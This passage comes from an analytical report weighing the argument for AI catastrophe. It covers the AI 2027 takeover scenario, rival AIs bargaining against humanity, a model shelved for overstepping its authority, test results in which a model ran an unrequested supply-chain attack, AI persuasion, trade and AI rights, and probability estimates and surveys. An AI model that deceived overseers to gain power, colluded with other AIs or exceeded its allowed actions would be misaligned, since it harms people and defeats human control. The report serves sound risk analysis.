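The industrial steps are easiest to check against experience. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 542,000 new industrial robots in 2024, so the million a month in *AI 2027* would be a 22-fold increase. *AI 2027* compares the build-up to the conversion of factories in the Second World War, when American aircraft production rose about sixteenfold in the five years from 1939 to 1944. The scenario allows far less time and relies on superintelligent managers to make up the difference.

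How fast output doubles after that matters as much. If it doubled every year from the end of 2028, factories would make about 32 million more robots by mid-2030, one for roughly every 110 workers in the world. If it doubled every three months, they would make about 270 million, or one for every 13. A robot that works day and night could replace several people, so 270 million might be enough to run an industrial economy, but 32 million probably would not be. In the scenario, the doubling time is about a year for a robot economy on its own, and somewhat less while it can trade with people.

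Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, disputes the last row in *My response to AI 2027* (2025). He complains that the story gives one side the powers of advanced AI and leaves everyone else without them. He argues that a world that has cured most diseases should also be much better at detecting new ones and cleaning indoor air. He wants individuals to have AI that runs on their own machines and is loyal to them. Kokotajlo, in the comments on *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, answers that in this ending nobody ever learns how to make an AI loyal to people. The reply is consistent with the story, but it means that the attack succeeds partly because the goals premise holds for every advanced AI at once. If even some of them were loyal, Buterin's defences would be available.

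In *AI 2027*, the institutional steps come first, and the physical ones depend on them. At the end of 2027 Agent-5 could plausibly attempt a coup, but people could probably still "pull the plug", so it keeps earning their trust. Governments give it its factories and weapons. *AI 2027* thus accepts much of Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction, and the dispute is about whether governments would behave this way. A shorter version of *AI 2027* says the rollout is not very difficult for the AI because people wanted it anyway. dkalish similarly expects profit and the race with China to overcome the obstacles.

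OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra because it overstepped its authority in tests is a small piece of evidence on the other side. But OpenAI gave up a public release, while the committee in the story votes on whether to keep using a model inside the company, where the benefits are larger and outsiders see less.

### Results on hacking and persuasion

An AI that nobody had put in charge would need other ways to escape human control. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists abilities that could help, including deception and making working copies of itself. It says that most leading developers now test new models for such abilities. The report distinguishes active loss of control, in which an AI undermines its overseers, from passive loss of control, in which people rely on AI so heavily that their control weakens. The tests mainly concern active loss of control.

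In September 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported results from simulated tests of a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI's protections against hacking switched off. According to The Next Web, the model completed a supply-chain attack, which reaches its victims through software or services they rely on, in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. Nobody had asked for the attack, and its targets were outside the task.

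At those odds, at least one of ten independent attempts would succeed about 97 per cent of the time, but in a real network the first failure might alert the defenders, who could also be using AI. The result is therefore weak evidence of how likely an AI is to break into a well-defended military system. But it does weaken the claim that an AI can gain access only when someone grants it, and the success rate rose nearly fivefold from one model to the next.

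Narayanan and Kapoor made a testable prediction that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. They reasoned that human skill at this is already near the limit. AI Futures Project replied that no single human level exists that could be near the limit, since every generation produces someone better than the last champion.

A June 2026 preprint by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, from the Institute and the University of Oxford, supports the reply. AI systems out-persuaded debate champions and were nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real money for charity. This does not quite refute the forecast, because donors may want to give to charity even though it costs them money. But it now looks doubtful that trained people are close to the limit of persuasion.

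Persuading a stranger to donate is also much easier than persuading a general to give up command. *AI 2027* doesn't depend on persuasion that difficult, and says its story would still make sense if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical lobbyist. In the scenario, officials already want to believe Agent-5, and it can point to a rival country.

### One winner or many competitors

In the 2008 debate, Hanson objected that no single AI would get far enough ahead to overpower everyone else. Farming and industry each transformed the world through many improvements that spread between people and countries, and he expected AI to develop in the same way. A company that made its system a little better would sell the improvement, lose staff to competitors or be copied by them, so many AIs would develop alongside each other under law and trade.

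Yudkowsky thought that an AI able to improve its own design would keep most of the gain to itself. He compared this to the first nuclear reactor, built in 1942. Its reaction died away when each neutron produced slightly fewer than one more on average, but doubled about every two minutes when each produced 1.0006. He also pointed out that fairly small differences between human and chimpanzee brains have had enormous consequences. On this view, a project slightly ahead when its AI crossed such a threshold could be impossible to catch days later.

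The 2026 evidence looks more like Hanson's picture. Early in September, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tied for first place with 53 points on the Intelligence Index, which the firm Artificial Analysis compiles from many benchmarks. Three weeks later, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58. The Chinese company Xiaomi reported a score of 46.3 for its MiMo-V2.6-Pro, which anyone can download. However, these scores are for released models, and a company may have a much better one that it hasn't released.

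A short lead in time also becomes a larger lead in ability if progress speeds up. Suppose two developers are two months apart. If capability doubles every four months, the leader is 1.4 times as capable. If it doubles every month, the leader is four times as capable, and if it doubles every week, more than 400 times. In the scenario, the Chinese project is two months behind in August 2027, and the gap is growing because its AI speeds up research tenfold while the American project's AI speeds it up 25-fold. Today's close race is therefore good evidence against a lone winner only if the feedback premise is false, or true in a weak form.

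More competing AIs would not necessarily protect people. In the *AI 2027* scenario, two rival AIs with different goals make a deal against humanity to avoid fighting each other. Yudkowsky has long argued that superintelligences would bargain among themselves and leave people out.

Hanson argued in a 2009 blog post that AIs would need law to keep the peace with one another, and that people could live under the same law much as retired people do now. Young people could rob retired people, but an attack on property rights would threaten their own property too. This argument works if nobody can change the law for one group without weakening it for the rest. But settlers in North America kept strict property law among themselves while taking land from the people who already lived there.

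### Trade with a machine that is better at everything

Comparative advantage, which the economist David Ricardo explained in 1817, gives even a far superior AI a reason to trade with people. Suppose an AI can produce 1,000 designs or 100 repairs in an hour, and a person can produce one design or two repairs. The AI is better at both, but it gives up ten designs for each repair it does, while the person gives up only half a design.

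If they trade at five designs per repair, the person does two repairs in an hour and receives ten designs, ten times what they could have made alone. The AI pays ten designs and saves the time it needs to make twenty. Both are ten or so designs better off each hour. (All these numbers are invented, and so are those that follow.)

Now suppose that people need goods worth four designs per hour of work to survive. We can then change one part of the example at a time.

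| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| The AI gets better robots and can do 1,000 repairs an hour | A repair is worth at most one design to it, so a person earns at most two an hour and needs four |
| The land and energy one person lives on would yield 30 designs an hour if machines used them | Machines outbid anyone who lives on a wage of ten |
| The AI could seize property worth 30 designs an hour, with a 95 per cent chance of success and at a cost of two | Seizure is worth 26.5 on average, and trade is worth ten |

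In the top row both sides still gain from trade, as Ricardo's theory says, but the person starves. Something like this happened to American horses and mules, whose numbers fell from about 26 million around 1915 to some three million by 1960. Unlike horses, people can own things. Someone with shares in the robots doesn't need a wage, and a government could tax the machines to support everyone else.

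Ownership matters in the second case too. A person who owns the land can rent it out for 30 and live well, while a tenant has to leave. The same problem determines what happens in the race ending. By 2030 the robots have filled their own zones and much of the ocean, and a few human industries still trade with them, but the land is worth more to Consensus-1 without people on it.

Ownership does not prevent seizure, and whether an AI would gain by seizing property depends on its chance of success. With a 50 per cent chance and a cost of 12, an attack would be worth only three, so the AI would do better to keep trading. Grace expects that, for most goals, taking over would not be worthwhile. Taking over the universe would help her find romance, she says, but it would take so much effort that it is never the best way to do so. She accepts that it would be easier for a superintelligence, but asks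 whether it would be easy enough to change from a laughable option to the obvious one. No one has a good estimate of how much easier it would be.

### Rights as a route to peace

The law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argue in "AI Rights for Human Safety" that current law makes conflict more likely. An AI can't own anything, so its owner keeps whatever it earns and may shut it down at any time. In the example, peace is then worth nothing to the AI, so even the poor gamble worth three is better. If the AI could keep its ten, it would do better by trading. Salib and Goldstein therefore propose letting AI systems make contracts, hold property and sue for harm. Many small trades would follow, and each side would lose future gains if it attacked.

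Matthew Barnett of Mechanize makes a similar case. War destroys things both sides want, so parties with different goals usually do better by compromising. An AI with no lawful way to pursue its goals has more reason to use deception or force.

The proposal conflicts with Grace's reasons for optimism. She counts the lack of wages and legal rights among the things that would stop AI systems from accumulating power. Giving AIs wages and rights might make a sudden attack less likely but speed up a gradual takeover, in which they come to own most of the economy by legal means. Whether that is a good trade-off depends on which danger is greater, and on whether people would keep enough property and political power to live securely.

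Yudkowsky rejects the hope that trade or plenty would protect us. In a 2024 essay, he argues that a superintelligence with the whole solar system at its disposal would not spare the Earth just because it easily could. The Earth receives about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light. The same fraction of Bernard Arnault's fortune, which Yudkowsky put at $170 billion, is $77, and he points out that Arnault won't give you that sum just because he can afford to. He adds that Ricardo's theory compares trade with no trade, and doesn't show that trading with people is worth more than killing them and using their land.

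He is right on both points. An AI would not have a reason to spare people just because it would give up little by doing so. But if it would give up little, even a slight concern for people might be enough to save them, so the argument again depends on the AI's goals. The example also assumes an AI that can already build around the Sun. An earlier AI that still needed people to make its chips and maintain its power supply would lose a great deal by attacking them.

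That dependence would shrink as robots improved, which would change several of the numbers at once. Robots that could do the repairs people do now would lower the value of human work and let an AI survive a war that stopped people from working. Trade would therefore protect people least once machines no longer needed them. Rights and treaties agreed before then would have to hold afterwards, and on Hanson's account they would hold only if the AIs still depended on the same law to protect them from one another.

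## How are probabilities of catastrophe estimated, and can they be trusted?

A forecaster has to combine doubts about every premise into one estimate of how likely catastrophe is, but in public debate people usually cite only that number. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the chance that AI will wipe out humanity within the next decade at more than 10 per cent. L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) gives the period as the next decade in its text but as "this decade" in the summary at the top. If the risk were the same every year, 10 per cent over ten years would be about 1 per cent a year, while 10 per cent by the end of 2030 would be about 2.4 per cent a year.

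Other warnings give no probability. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano spoke of a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term. Losing control is also a different event from extinction. Forecasts can be compared only if they state an event and a deadline, and each depends on what the forecaster assumes people will do to prevent the event.

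### Carlsmith's six numbers

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) is the best-known attempt to estimate the probability of catastrophe premise by premise. It gives a probability for each of six premises, with a deadline of 2070, and each probability assumes that the earlier premises are true. These premises divide the argument differently from the six used so far in this report, and none of them requires an intelligence explosion. The last column, added here, shows what the final probability would be if that one premise were certain.

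| Premise | Probability | Result if certain |
|---|---|---|
| People can affordably build AI that makes plans, understands power and beats the best humans at tasks that confer power | 65% | 7.9% |
| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 6.4% |
| Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than flawed ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 12.8% |
| Some flawed systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 7.9% |
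| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 12.8% |
| The result is an existential catastrophe, meaning a drastic loss of humanity's future potential | 95% | 5.4% |

The six figures multiply to 5.1 per cent, which Carlsmith rounds to 5. In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10 per cent.

The third and fifth premises, which roughly correspond to the goals and power premises, matter most because their probabilities have the most room to rise. Making either certain would multiply the result by two and a half, while making the last premise certain would hardly change it. A reader who thinks AI progress since 2021 has settled the first two premises can set both to 100 per cent, which raises the result to 9.9 per cent. But the other probabilities might then have to change too, because developers would have less time to learn to make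 such AI safe if it arrived decades before 2070.

Small differences in judgement about each premise can greatly change the product of their probabilities. Six premises at 46 per cent each give about 1 per cent, while six at 86 per cent each give about 40 per cent. Carlsmith got roughly this range when he tried low and high values for his own premises. He also admits that his central estimate moves between 1 and 10 per cent depending on his mood.

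### Why a product can be too low

Multiplying the probabilities is correct only if each one assumes that the earlier premises are true, and Carlsmith warns that people find this hard to imagine. Suppose three steps each have a 50 per cent chance. If they are independent, the chance of all three is 12.5 per cent. Now suppose that all three depend on whether AI developers are careless, which is also 50 per cent likely. Each step is 90 per cent likely if they are careless and 10 per cent likely if not. Each still has a 50 per cent chance overall, but the chance of all three is now 36.5 per cent.

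The number of steps can also distort the result. Someone who won't give any step more than 90 per cent will give a ten-step argument at most 35 per cent and a twenty-step argument at most 12, however good the evidence. Yudkowsky calls this mistake the "multiple stage fallacy". As a check, Carlsmith restated his argument with three premises, at 65, 35 and 20 per cent, which gives 4.6 per cent. The check is weak, as he says, because he was already used to thinking about the original six premises.

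Multiplying the probabilities of an argument's premises also leaves out catastrophes that could happen even if one of the premises were false. For example, somebody might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without a strong incentive to do so. Carlsmith therefore calls his result a lower bound for catastrophes caused by power-seeking AI, and would add a percentage point or two to account for these other possibilities. His estimate excludes cases where people use obedient AI to do terrible things.

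### Why a story can seem too likely

The opposite mistake is to accept a vivid story without counting its steps. In one common story, an AI wipes out humanity with an engineered virus. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning with a doctorate in microbiology, compares making such a virus to building with Lego without instructions. The order of assembly, the temperature and the surroundings all have to be right, and one misplaced piece can ruin the virus. The AI would also need a laboratory and a way to spread it. If a plan has five such steps, each with a 70 per cent chance of success, it has about a 17 per cent chance of working.

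Defenders answer that a superintelligence could find a way round an obstacle. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project suggests that it could trick a person into making the virus, and Nate Soares suggests that it could use an automated laboratory. Having several options does raise the odds of success, because only one needs to work. But each option has its own steps, and a failed attempt could warn people, so naming an option doesn't show that it is likely to succeed.

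Even a careful count of the steps to catastrophe leaves the probability of each step uncertain. *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, Bates's entry in an essay contest on AI forecasts, models that uncertainty and gives a best estimate of about 1.6 per cent for the risk of catastrophe. Bates argues that averages are misleading here, because plausible values for a step can differ by a factor of ten or more, and that the true risk is more likely than not to be under 3 per cent.

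That may be right but still a poor guide to action. Suppose a coin toss decides whether you board an aeroplane with a 0.1 per cent chance of crashing or one with a 10 per cent chance. Your overall chance of crashing is the average, about 5 per cent. An even chance of being on the safer plane would be little comfort.

### Can anyone justify a number?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think all these calculations rest on guesses. In their 2024 essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they say a forecaster can persuade a sceptic with past cases, a reliable theory, or a good forecasting record, and that none of these exists for extinction by AI.

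A car insurer estimates risk from past accidents among similar drivers, and choosing a different group of drivers might change the estimate by about 20 per cent. To estimate the risk from AI, forecasters have compared it with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed large numbers of people. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these comparisons helps predict whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

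Theory is more useful for estimating the risk from asteroids than the risk from AI. Astronomers can extrapolate from thousands of observed small impacts to the frequency of large ones, and physicists can use data from nuclear tests to calculate how large an impact must be to darken the sky and ruin harvests. The unknowns about AI concern technology and government, and nobody has comparable equations for those. The growth and research models discussed earlier cover parts of the argument, but their results change completely when uncertain inputs change a little.

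The most original argument is that forecasting records are a poor test of whether someone exaggerates very small risks. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a probability below 1 per cent. That forecaster would overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to tell the two apart with one common scoring rule, and about a trillion with another.

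Their conclusion that nobody can detect this kind of exaggeration goes too far. It is hard to detect only because rare events make up so little of their hypothetical test. Suppose a forecaster gave a 1 per cent chance to each of 1,000 unrelated, extremely unlikely events. If those forecasts were right, the probability that none of the events would happen is about 1 in 23,000, so if none did, we would have strong evidence that the forecaster was exaggerating. A deeper problem is that skill at forecasting rare floods or bankruptcies may not carry over to forecasting AI takeover.

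### When the number matters for a decision

Governments still have to decide what to do, and one that refuses to estimate the risk and carries on as before is acting as if the risk were small. A reader of the essay replied that if the forecasts are too unreliable to justify restricting AI, it is hard to see how Narayanan and Kapoor can be confident in their claim that restrictions would probably *increase* the risk.

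Their own proposal is to choose policies that suit a range of estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. A rough calculation shows how far this can go. If we value a life at $10 million, as Jones does, the lives of about 340 million Americans are worth $3,400 trillion. Suppose a safety programme costs $50 billion and would cut the risk by a tenth. It is worth the money if the risk is above 0.015 per cent, a level that nearly every published estimate exceeds. Now suppose that a long halt to AI development would cost $50 trillion in lost benefits and halve the risk. It is worthwhile only if the risk is above 2.9 per cent, which is within the range that experts dispute. (Both policies and their costs are invented.)

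Doubts about the estimated probability of catastrophe are a serious objection to halting AI development, but not to precautions that impose little burden. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a government must justify restrictions on people's freedom with reasons those people could reasonably accept, and that a guess isn't enough. They also warn that anyone who places almost unlimited value on future generations can justify nearly any policy at nearly any probability of catastrophe.

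A forecast may be low because it assumes people will take precautions. Astronomers might give a dangerous asteroid little chance of destroying civilisation because they expect engineers to deflect it, but their low estimate would be a bad reason to cancel the deflection. Likewise, a commenter on Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, suggests that some optimistic forecasts of AI probably assume that governments will step in.

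### What the surveys asked

Katja Grace has led the largest surveys of AI researchers, for the research group AI Impacts. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. The next survey was in December 2024, but AI Impacts didn't publish the results until September 2026, according to Smartmania's Czech news report *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. The Forecasting Research Institute compares AI experts with "superforecasters", people with excellent records of predicting events such as elections and wars. It ran a months-long tournament in 2022, published the results in 2023, and described a more recent survey in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*.

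| Survey | Event | Median answer |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 5% |
| AI Impacts, December 2024 (1,489 answers) | The same | 10% |
| Forecasting Research Institute tournament, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | Experts 3%, superforecasters 0.38% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, May–June 2026 | An AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050 | Experts 62%, superforecasters 70% |

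The figure doubles between the first two rows, which are about a year apart. Unless both figures come from the same wording, the increase may reflect the question as much as the researchers' views. The 2023 survey used several versions of the question, and one of them already had a median of 10 per cent, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*.

Respondents also disagreed widely, which the median doesn't show. In the December 2024 survey, a quarter of them gave 1 per cent or less and a quarter gave 25 per cent or more, which pulled the mean up to 18 per cent. About three quarters of those who answered put the risk at 1 per cent or higher, so there is at least some agreement that it isn't negligible, although Hanania concludes that the field can't agree on anything.

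Only about a tenth of the researchers whom AI Impacts contacted for that survey replied. If the other nine tenths would have given an average of 2 per cent, the true mean would be 3.6 per cent rather than 18. Their views are unknown, but at least one refusal in an earlier round was related to the survey's subject. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part after reading the questions. He says in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that many of the questions were written from the perspective of people who already believe in existential risk. Some required respondents to assume that machines will outperform humans at every task. Grace replies that critics have misunderstood the method and underestimate how robust it is.

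A University College London team asked AI researchers open questions about AI, without prompting them about extinction, and sorted thousands of answers by hand. According to Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, the researchers' concerns were more immediate and more social than human extinction. This is good evidence of what is on researchers' minds, but it doesn't contradict the other surveys, because a researcher can put the chance of extinction at 5 per cent and still mention misinformation first.

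In *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, Sandle (2026) reports that more than half of the researchers in a newer survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. They could support that because of job losses or cyberattacks and still think extinction very unlikely.

### Why superforecasters give lower numbers

In the 2022 tournament, the experts' median probability of extinction was about eight times the superforecasters'. Yet superforecasters seem to take AI seriously, because in the 2026 survey they gave serious harm a slightly higher probability than the experts did. The two groups seem to disagree about how likely serious harm is to escalate to the death of everyone. Carlsmith's fifth premise concerns a similar escalation, and it is one of the two premises that most affect his result.

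Superforecasters and AI experts probably give different estimates partly because they reason differently. Superforecasters usually start from how often similar things have happened, and no technology has ever wiped out humanity. AI experts are more likely to start from how a system might work and what could go wrong. The superforecasters' approach is better if AI resembles earlier technologies, but the past is a poor guide if AI is the first technology that can make its own plans.

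Self-selection can also bias these estimates. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that people often become AI researchers because they believe AI can change the world, and then work among colleagues who believe the same. They suspect that forecasters, many of whom have links to groups worried about extinction, are biased in the same direction. If so, the superforecasters' figure was low despite that bias.

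The gap remained even though the participants had months to persuade one another and were offered money for doing so. Few changed their minds. A follow-up study traced much of the disagreement to general views of the world beyond AI. Narayanan and Kapoor would trust the superforecasters more if they had to choose, because earlier research found that training in forecasting improves predictions more than knowledge of a subject does. That research concerned events whose outcomes people could check within a few years, so it offers only limited support for a forecast about 2100.

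### Who counts as an expert?

In the Prospect article, the science writer Philip Ball says journalists assume that the people who make AI must know best. When Geoffrey Hinton told a BBC interviewer that Hubinger's figure was "not unreasonable", she could only say "Wow. Oh my god." The linguist Emily Bender says the news media are too ready to believe people inside the industry and put critics in a "sceptics box". Milton Mueller says in a Georgia Tech press release that computer scientists are often poor judges of a technology's social and political effects.

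These complaints are fair when applied to a single probability for the whole argument, because nobody is an expert on all of it. An engineer who trains AI models knows a lot about Carlsmith's third premise but perhaps no more than anyone else about the fifth, which depends on armies, governments and public health. The same limit applies to the critics, since a linguist or a scholar of internet governance has no special knowledge of what reinforcement learning does to a model's goals. It makes more sense to ask each kind of expert about the premise they know.

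*AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed articles on AI and existential risk, found by searching two large databases of academic journals in September 2024. Many gave probabilities or dates for catastrophe. Hardly any discussed the chips, money and politics that AI development depends on, though Thorstad's paper on the singularity did. The review argues that putting a number on a guess makes it look objective and gives authority to the person who offers it.

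The review gives good reason not to trust a probability merely because it appears in a journal. It is weaker as a judgement on the catastrophe argument because, as the review notes, its search left out the reports, books and blogs where most of the debate takes place. Most of the economic work on computing power and automated research also appeared after the search. Some of the papers the review criticises tie the danger to machines becoming conscious, which none of Carlsmith's premises requires.

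### Motives and failed predictions

Critics often say that AI companies gain from frightening people, since a product that could end the world must be powerful. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* observes that the people who talk most about existential risk have done as much as anyone to speed up the industry. The nonprofit Palisade Research interviewed current and former employees of three leading AI companies. When the conversation turned to marketing, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind said people should be suspicious of her because an AI laboratory pays her. In the same series, Geoffrey Irving, who has worked for OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at about 50%. According to Smartmania, Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts and says they are not a representative sample.

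We can use Bayes' rule to work out how much a warning should change our minds, given the motives of the person who makes it. Suppose you think the chance of catastrophe is 5 per cent, and an insider warns you of it. If insiders are twice as likely to warn when the danger is real as when it isn't, your estimate should rise to about 9.5 per cent. If they would give the same warning either way, because it attracts investors, your estimate should stay at 5 per cent rather than fall, because an untrustworthy warning is no evidence that we are safe. The same reasoning applies to critics who own shares in AI companies or run businesses that regulation would hurt. Someone with no financial motive, like Coxon, is more likely to be sincere but could still easily be wrong.

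Another kind of evidence is how often past predictions of doom have come true. In 1968 the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. Famines killed far fewer people than he predicted, partly because new crop varieties raised harvests. Carlsmith takes this kind of record seriously. He has a general sense that detailed visions of the future like his own usually turn out wrong, and he notes that most people he discusses AI with are already worried about it.

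The record of failed predictions of human extinction is hard to turn into a probability. One old rule puts the chance of something that has never happened in *n* trials at 1/(*n* + 2). After twenty failed predictions, the next would have a 4.5 per cent chance of coming true, close to Carlsmith's figure, while after a thousand it would have a 0.1 per cent chance. The result depends on whether we count only scientists' warnings or every prophecy of the end of the world. Narayanan and Kapoor find the same problem in the defenders' forecasts, so a critic who accepts their argument can't also treat failed prophecies as a reliable measure of the risk from AI.

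Two other facts limit what we can learn from the record. Nobody would survive to record a correct prediction of human extinction, so every such prediction in the record had to be wrong. Some warnings also fail to come true because people act on them. In the 1970s chemists warned that certain refrigerants and spray-can gases would destroy the ozone layer. In 1987 governments agreed to phase them out, and the layer is now slowly recovering.
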